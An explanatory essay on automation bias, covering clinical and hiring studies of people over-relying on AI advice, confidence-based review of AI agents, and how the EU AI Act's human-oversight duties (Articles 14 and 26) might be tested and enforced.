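For *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed an AI had produced the suggestions, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

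| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap between the two columns overstates the harm. The columns cover different mammograms and, as in the first trial in Pakistan, nobody worked without advice, so part of the gap is the benefit of good advice. A wrong category also doesn't always mean a missed cancer. Categories 1 and 2 both mean the radiologist sees no sign of cancer, so confusing them makes little difference to the patient.

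Still, the radiologists improved little on the AI's suggestions. Copying every suggestion would have scored 70% on the 40 mammograms, while the inexperienced radiologists scored about 62% overall and the very experienced about 71%.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 each time.

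Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 trainee radiologists 15 invented breast cases with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Each case had two versions, one with a sensible estimate and one with a wrong one, and each trainee saw one version at random. Trainees early in their residency recommended the right next step 77.3% of the time with sensible estimates and 45.3% with wrong ones. Advanced trainees did almost as well with wrong estimates (89.3%) as with sensible ones (90.7%).

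Experience therefore protected readers almost completely in these two studies but only partly in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment. The trainees' task was easier in one respect, because they read written descriptions of the findings and did not have to spot anything in an image. The wrong estimates were also off by 33 to 80 percentage points. Advanced trainees noticed this and gave them a median confidence of 1 out of 5.

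An AI can also mislead radiologists by failing to mark a cancer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study in which radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. Eye tracking showed they also looked at those cancers less. A missing mark gives radiologists no reason to look again, whereas a wrong mark at least draws their attention to a spot they can judge.

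In a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch suggested showing radiologists how probable each AI output is and making them feel accountable for their decisions. The experiment did not test either idea.

### How the Swedish trial divided the reading

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial compared this double reading with a procedure in which an AI score determined how many radiologists read each mammogram. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure and reports interim results for the first 80,000 women.

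The software, Transpara, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination scored 1 to 9, and two read each one scored 10. The software also flagged roughly the top 1% of examinations as extra high risk, and radiologists had instructions to recall these women for more tests unless the finding was obviously harmless. The table shows where the radiologists found cancers in the interim analysis.

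| AI score | Radiologists | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,100 |
| 8 or 9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10, not extra high risk | Two | 2,385 | 72 | 33 |
| 10, extra high risk | Two | 490 | 136 | About 4 |

Another 306 examinations got no score because the software failed, and they went through ordinary double reading.

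For scores of 8 and above, the software could also mark suspicious spots on the image. Radiologists searched the image themselves first and switched on these marks only at the end, much as Ghanem recommends for reviewers in general. But they knew the overall score from the start, so even their first reading was not independent of the AI. The two radiologists were not independent of each other either, because in this region the second reader normally sees the first reader's verdict.

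Lång and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the score early to bias their reading. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when they knew the risk was low and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was high. Suppose a shadow is 20 times as common in women with cancer as in women without it. If a woman's chance of cancer is 1 in 5,000, the shadow raises it to only 0.4%. If her chance is 1 in 14, the average for a score of 10, the shadow raises it to about 61%. It makes sense to recall the second woman but not the first. However, the AI's score probably already reflects the shadow, so a radiologist who combines the two may count some evidence twice.

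People also tend to become less vigilant in work like reading the low-risk list. A radiologist reading examinations scored 1 to 7 would find one cancer in about 100 hours, at the 50 examinations an hour that Lång and colleagues assume.

### More cancers found with less reading

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports what the radiologists found in the full trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the *interval cancers*, which are those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years. The table combines the two reports, and its interval cancer numbers are calculated from the published rates.

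| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group's examinations to read, so differences in the radiologists' skill cannot easily explain the result. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI, almost entirely because most examinations no longer had a second reader. At 50 readings an hour, that would save about 970 hours. The researchers did not measure reading time, and radiologists may have spent some of the saved time looking at the AI's scores and marks.

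The 12% fall in the rate of interval cancers was not statistically significant, but the trial's main aim was to show that the rate would not rise much when one radiologist did the work of two. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the AI procedure met that limit.

Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared afterwards. Because the women were randomly assigned, both groups should have had about the same number of cancers to begin with. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have been found before the next screening. Finding them early may have made treatment easier or led to treatment of growths that would never have caused harm.

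The types of cancer suggest that much of the extra detection was useful. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of the increase was in small tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue, and the number of lowest-grade in situ cancers did not increase. But as Sánchez points out, none of the trial's three reports measured overtreatment or deaths from breast cancer.

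Interval cancers count as misses in the 80.5% and 73.8% figures, but even a careful reader could not have caught some of them, because they were invisible on the earlier mammogram or grew afterwards. According to Lång and colleagues, earlier studies found highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram in only about 20% to 30% of interval cancers.

### Why both results can be true

Dratsch and colleagues measured how radiologists performed when the AI's advice was wrong, while MASAI measured their overall performance. A reviewer who is easily misled can still do better with an AI that is rarely wrong. In the Dratsch laboratory study, 30% of the 40 suggestions were wrong, and the very experienced radiologists scored about 71%. If only 2% had been wrong, equally misled radiologists would have scored about 82%.

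The same reasoning applies to missed cancers. Suppose, as in the eye-tracking study, that radiologists find 71% of cancers on their own and 39% of those that the AI fails to mark. If the AI marks 90% of all cancers and radiologists find 80% of the ones it marks, they find about 76% overall, five percentage points more than without AI. At these rates, radiologists find more cancers with AI than without it as long as it marks more than 78% of them, but a woman whose cancer it misses is much less likely to have it found than if her radiologist had worked without AI.

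MASAI therefore does not show that Swedish radiologists resisted wrong advice. Lång and colleagues concluded that the scores and marks had not introduced a harmful automation bias, because false alarms did not increase. But a radiologist who read less carefully after seeing a low score would miss cancers rather than raise false alarms. Those misses would add to the number of interval cancers. That number did not rise, but better detection elsewhere could have offset the misses.

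The evidence is clearer that the radiologists did not simply obey the AI's warnings. In the full trial they recalled only 38.9% of the women with extra-high-risk scores, despite the instruction to recall all but the obvious false alarms. In the interim analysis they recalled 189 women with these scores, of whom 136 had cancer. The recall figures alone do not show how many of the 301 women they did not recall had a cancer that they wrongly dismissed.

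The form of the advice may also matter. Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists saw a complete verdict they could copy. The Swedish radiologists saw a risk score and, later, marks on the image, but they still had to decide whether to recall the woman. DeepMind's fact-checkers likewise did better with evidence than with verdicts. MASAI cannot confirm this explanation because it changed the number of readers, the scores and the marks at once.

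The setting also differed, because the Swedish radiologists were deciding about real patients. Fourteen of the 16 had more than five years' experience. The radiologists also learned how recalled women's tests turned out. Hernström and colleagues suggest that this feedback may have increased the radiologists' trust in the AI, which would help explain why the gain in detection grew from 20% in the interim analysis to 29% in the full trial. But Lång and colleagues had warned that evidence of the AI's safety could itself lead to over-reliance.

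Other programmes have had good results with different procedures. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, also from Sweden, radiologists did not see the AI's results while reading, so the AI could not influence them. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, examinations that the AI scored above a threshold went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged them. In a Korean study, where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, cancer detection was 13.8% higher with AI support. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* averages the results of MASAI and these two studies but advises against using the average, because the studies were designed to answer different questions.

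AI also seems to help in routine use. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection in Denmark's national programme rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 examinations with AI, while false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. In a German study of 463,094 women, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither comparison was randomised, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gains.

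### Beating the better of the two

In MASAI, radiologists with AI did better than radiologists without it. The trial had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it cannot show whether radiologists with AI also did better than AI alone. In ScreenTrustCAD, AI alone detected about 98% as many cancers as two radiologists (confidence interval 93% to 104%).

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, across many tasks, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

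One likely reason is that a person has to know when to overrule the AI. People who are better at the task than the AI usually recognise its mistakes, but those who are worse often replace right answers with wrong ones. The type of task also mattered. Combinations of people and AI tended to lose when people had to choose between options, as reviewers do, and did better when people created something, such as a text.

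The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks. If the pattern still holds, adding a reviewer would lower performance more often now. But in nearly all of the experiments, a person made the final decision on every case after seeing the AI's output. The average is therefore weak evidence about arrangements that send people only some of the cases, as DeepMind's fact-checking system did, or that give some cases more reviewers than others, as MASAI did.

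### How much review a system needs

An organisation that sends people only some cases needs a way to choose them. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, a paper from Scale AI, propose a method for working out how much human review an AI agent needs to reach a chosen level of reliability. They tested 16 agents on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether someone in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave a verdict and stated its confidence. Verdicts above a confidence threshold stood, and the rest would go to a clinician. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

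s × a + (1 − s) × h,

where s is the share of verdicts that stand without review, a is the share of those that are right, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end up right.

Chatrath and colleagues chose each agent's threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. To qualify, an agent had to reach 76% reliability with a margin for chance. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but GPT-5.4 qualified with 39.2% of its cases going to review, compared with 29.6% for Sonnet 5.

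Sonnet 5 needed less review than GPT-5.4 because its confidence better predicted whether it was right. About 84% of its unreviewed verdicts were correct, compared with 78% of GPT-5.4's. With 90% of reviewed cases ending up correct, Sonnet 5's overall reliability was about 86% (0.704 × 84% + 0.296 × 90%), and GPT-5.4's was about 83%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's confidence took only five different values, and it met the requirement only when a person reviewed every case.

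The amounts of review needed at a single target are not very reliable. Qwen 3.7 Plus and MiniMax M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was the better guide, but Qwen needed review of 61.9% of cases and MiniMax 33.9%. Qwen's figure was higher because it had no threshold close to the one it needed, and the nearest workable one sent far more cases to review than necessary.

A bigger weakness is that Chatrath and colleagues had no clinicians review the verdicts and simply assumed that 90% of reviewed cases would end up right. Real reviewers may well do worse. Suppose half of the verdicts sent for review are right and reviewers never change a right one to a wrong one. They would then have to catch and correct 80% of the wrong verdicts to reach 90%. If they corrected only 39%, as the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* did with silent defects, about 70% of reviewed cases would end up right.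 That would be enough for Sonnet 5 to qualify, since its threshold is 67.7%, but not GPT-5.4, whose threshold is 80.5%.

With this kind of selective review, radiologists in the interim analysis of the Swedish trial would have skipped the examinations with scores of 1 to 7 and saved about two-thirds of their remaining readings. They would have missed up to six of the 244 cancers they found, though some of the women with those cancers may have reported a lump and been recalled anyway. Lång and colleagues instead had a radiologist read every examination, partly because the legal and ethical position of AI reading alone was uncertain.

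## The European Union's legal duty of human oversight

In 2024, after the Swedish trial had begun, the European Union adopted the AI Act. Article 14 of the act will require human oversight of many AI systems, though this duty does not apply yet, and it mentions automation bias specifically.

### What Article 14 asks for

Article 14 covers two kinds of "high-risk" system. The first is products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices, and safety components of those products. The second is systems with sensitive uses that the Act lists in an annex. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples. The duty will therefore cover software that ranks job applicants or grades students, but normally not a coding agent or a chatbot that a lawyer uses for research. *Automation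 Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

The companies that develop these systems must design them so that people can "effectively" oversee them in use. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

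- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- interrupt the system safely, for example with a stop button

An overseer could have all five abilities and still approve every wrong output, because Article 14 does not set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. It also does not generally require a person to approve each output, so a system can comply without a human in the loop.

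The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face caught on camera against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The second check adds less if both people mistake the same similar-looking faces for a match. The text has no rule on whether the second person may see the first one's verdict.

The two-person rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate there. A false match can do some of its worst damage in those fields, for example by leading to an arrest.

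### Providers and deployers

The Act divides responsibility between the *provider*, which develops the system, and the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. Under Article 14, the provider must build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and suspend its use if there is reason to think it presents a risk. If a system with one of the listed uses makes or helps make decisions about people, the deployer must tell them so.

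Suppose a company buys software that ranks job applicants. The software's provider decides whether the recruiter sees the reasons for a ranking and how easily the recruiter can change it, but the employer decides how many applications the recruiter must check each day. Article 26 sets no limit on that number and leaves deployers, such as this employer, free to organise their own resources.

### When the duties apply

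The duties for the listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force and postponed them, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. The official text, which is available in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets these dates:

| High-risk systems | Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
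|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and education | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

In December 2026, no organisation has to comply with either article. Some systems may never have to, because the Act covers a system already on the market or in use before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. For example, an employer that starts using hiring software in November 2027 could be exempt for as long as the software's design does not change significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

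The Omnibus also moved machinery into a group of products that Article 14 does not directly apply to. For other products, the Commission may limit the duty where existing safety law protects people at least as well.

The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. A provider that follows a *harmonised standard*, one that the EU has officially recognised, is presumed to comply with the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of these standards, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Providers therefore have little official detail on what counts as effective oversight.

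### Awareness and the causes of automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. But it only requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, not to reduce it. They argue that a paragraph in the user manual is not enough, because the article also requires oversight to be effective.

Warning people about automation bias probably does little to prevent it. Wrong advice misled the physicians in Pakistan despite their AI training. Psychologists have linked automation bias to tiredness, workload, task difficulty, screen design and whether people must answer for their decisions, and a warning changes none of these.

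The provider has the explicit duty concerning automation bias but controls only some of its causes. It designs the screen and writes the instructions, while the deployer sets the workload and working conditions. Article 26, which covers the deployer's duties, does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the "necessary" training and support it requires should include measures against the bias, since Article 14 treats the problem as important. That is a sensible reading, but an employer could dispute it, and no court will have to decide until the duties apply.

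Guidance from data protection specialists is more direct about working conditions. *TechDispatch human oversight* (2025) recommends that organisations give overseers stable, healthy and fair conditions of work. The Omnibus, by contrast, loosened a related duty. Companies must support their staff's understanding of AI, but under the new text they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

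Naming only automation bias could also encourage the opposite mistake. A provider that wants to avoid blame might design its system so that overseers reject too many outputs, including correct ones. A recruiter might then wrongly reject a job applicant against the software's advice. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the legislators may have accepted this risk to keep humans in control of decisions.

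### Proving that an overseer was biased

A regulator would find the awareness duty hard to enforce because awareness is a state of mind. If a recruiter accepts a bad recommendation, that one decision rarely shows whether the recruiter trusted the software too much or simply agreed with it. Rerunning the whole process as an experiment would be slow and expensive, so Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses.

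Those experts could look at the time stamps in a system's records. If a recruiter approved 200 rankings at four seconds each, the recruiter cannot have read the applications. But two minutes per ranking would not prove that the recruiter had thought about the applications.

It may also be unclear what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which a provider calls its hiring software fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten women and ten men apply, and three women and four men get interviews. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the software fails the provider's test. But seven interviews cannot be split more evenly between the two groups. An overseer who accepted this result would have missed an error by the provider's definition, though most people would say there was no error.

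The human's actual contribution matters more under the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, than under the AI Act. The GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that a credit score can count as such a decision if the lender relies on it decisively, even though a person at the lender can decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could meet its oversight duties under the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

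Another gap in the Act is that a provider can avoid Article 14 by judging for itself that a system with a listed use poses no significant risk. One permitted ground is that the system is not meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment "without proper human review". This exemption relies on human review working, even though Article 14 exists partly because such review may fail.

### Whether oversight rules make things worse

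In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) surveyed 41 such policies. He argued that people generally cannot do what the policies ask of them, and that the policies therefore legitimise faulty algorithms. For example, a benefits agency whose software wrongly accuses people of fraud can answer its critics by pointing to the caseworker who approves each accusation. The agency and its supplier then escape some of the blame, and the software stays in use.

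Green proposes that, before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and present evidence that its plan for human oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and reject the proposal.

Besides human oversight, the AI Act has requirements on matters such as risk management, data and accuracy, and Article 14 particularly targets the risks that remain after a provider has met them. This answers part of Green's objection if regulators enforce the other requirements. It does not help if a provider treats the overseer as a reason to do less about accuracy.

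There is a good case for human oversight even if overseers catch few errors. Someone has to answer for a decision, and an applicant who is refused a loan needs somebody with the authority to change it. The applicant may also know facts that the overseer does not and, like the opposing side in *Mata*, has a reason to check the grounds for the decision.

The power to stop a system can also make a low catch rate more useful. Suppose a faulty update makes a benefits system wrongly reject 30 claims, and an overseer has only a 10% chance of noticing each wrong rejection. If those chances were independent, the overseer would have a 96% chance of noticing at least one wrong rejection and could then suspend the system. In practice, someone who misses the first wrong rejection will probably miss others like it. The overseer must also recognise that the error is part of a pattern, instead of correcting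 one claim and moving on.

These are strong reasons to give people a human to appeal to and someone who can switch the system off. But they don't justify accepting a less accurate system on the assumption that the overseer will correct it, because that assumption needs evidence about how professionals behave.

### A wrong grade from an AI or a colleague

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10 and a list of which of the five answers were correct. For about half the teachers, four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. For the others, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the suggestion was too lenient. The researchers told some teachers, chosen at random, that a colleague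 had given the suggested mark, and told the rest that an AI had. The teachers then gave their own marks.

The table shows the average distance between those marks and the fair mark. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged was 3 points off.

| Suggested mark | Said to come from a colleague | Said to come from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.39 points | 1.59 points |
| Too lenient | 1.94 points | 1.82 points |

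These figures measure distances, not the share of teachers who corrected the mark. If every teacher had either kept the 5 or given the fair mark, the figures for the harsh mark would mean that 54% corrected a colleague and 47% corrected an AI. For the lenient mark, they would mean that 35% corrected a colleague and 39% an AI. Some teachers presumably chose a mark in between, so the true shares may be quite different.

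In the paper's main estimate, teachers' marks were 22% further from the fair mark when a harsh suggestion came from an AI rather than a colleague. That estimate adjusts for the teachers' characteristics and where they work, while the unadjusted averages differ by 14%. For lenient suggestions, the difference could easily be due to chance, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an equally large effect of the AI label. A combined analysis did find that the label's effect depended on whether the suggestion was too harsh or too lenient.

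Teachers deferred most to the harsh AI mark if they were under 51, had a master's degree or doctorate, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. One of the researchers, Rigissa Megalokonomou, calls this "counterintuitive and concerning" in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*. The paper's conclusion is more cautious, because the estimates for some of these groups overlap with those for other teachers. The findings give employers reason not to assume that their most technically confident staff make the best overseers, but they are not enough evidence to exclude those staff.

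Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers saw strictness in an AI as a sign of competence. This explanation does not fit their data well, since teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's whether the mark was harsh or lenient. They also gave these ratings after marking, so they may have been justifying what they had just done.

For Article 14, the size of the remaining error matters more than whom it was attributed to. The teachers left roughly half of the harsh error in place whoever was said to have made it, although they had the necessary expertise and could work out the fair mark by doubling the number of correct answers. They had little at stake, since there was no real student and each completed survey earned a €0.50 donation to charity. A teacher who must face the student's parents would probably take more care, but would seldom have a list showing exactly which answers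 were right.

### Fair and discriminatory advice

The Commission's researchers ran an experiment on hiring and lending, two uses that the Act treats as high-risk. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Some received recommendations from an ordinary AI that discriminated, and others from an AI programmed to be fair. Both groups followed the advice equally often, about 55% of the time.

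EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision making* (2024), an earlier account of the study, says that overseers "largely ignored" the AI. Both descriptions may be right, because if each decision was a choice between two applicants, people who ignored the AI would still agree with it about half the time.

The professionals were no more likely to reject advice from the discriminatory version of the AI than from the other version. Automation bias explains this poorly, because they did not follow the AI blindly. They tended to accept recommendations that suited their own preferences, including a preference for applicants similar to themselves. If the two versions usually recommended the same applicant, some resistance to discrimination could have gone undetected.

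According to EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the fair version of the AI did reduce gender bias in the final decisions, though people's own biases still influenced them. The summary does not give the size of the reduction. The finding supports Green's view that institutions should fix the algorithm before they rely on the overseer.

In interviews and workshops, professionals often put their company's interests ahead of fairness. EU Policy Lab recommends clearer guidelines on when to override the AI, and data showing decision-makers how they have performed. A reminder about automation bias would do little to stop a recruiter who knowingly accepts an unfair recommendation because it suits the company. *TechDispatch human oversight* lists the belief that operators will have "fitting intentions" among the wrong assumptions behind oversight.

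### What a testable standard would measure

Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the "gold standard" might be to test each oversight arrangement for automation bias. Because testing is costly, they doubt that legislators or standards bodies would require it for every high-risk system. They propose a cheaper alternative, a checklist of the bias's known causes and remedies, which psychologists would verify. Such a checklist could show that a recruiter has 400 applications to review each day, but it would not measure how many errors the recruiter catches.

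For a heavily used system, a test need not take much staff time. If recruiters already review hundreds of recommendations a week, checking 100 seeded errors at five minutes each would take them a little over eight hours. Somebody would also have to prepare the errors and make sure that none affected a real applicant. If the recruiters caught 60, the true catch rate would probably be between 50% and 69%. An office that uses a system 20 times a year could not collect enough data, so it would have to rely on tests the provider had run with similar users.

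The overseers in the test should be the people who do the job, working at their normal speed with the normal screen, and they should not know which items are planted. Someone other than the provider should choose the errors, since a provider could pass by choosing obvious ones.

A standard would also have to limit false alarms. Suppose an AI is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases. Overseers correct 40% of those errors, but they also change 3% of the correct outputs to wrong ones. They remove 20 errors and add about 29, so review raises the number of wrong decisions from 50 to about 59. This arrangement would still satisfy a rule that required only a 40% catch rate. The experiment with Greek teachers cannot show whether the teachers would also have changed correct marks to wrong ones, because every suggested mark was wrong.

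Discrimination needs a different test because it may be impossible to say that any single rejection was wrong. A tester could submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the final decisions. If men did better than women with the same qualifications, the arrangement would fail the test, whether the bias came from the AI or the overseer.

Regulators would still have to choose the pass marks, and they could reasonably set higher ones for matching faces than for ranking job applications. The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, and most of the standards are unfinished. The guidelines or the standards could include a test of this kind before the first duties apply in December 2027.
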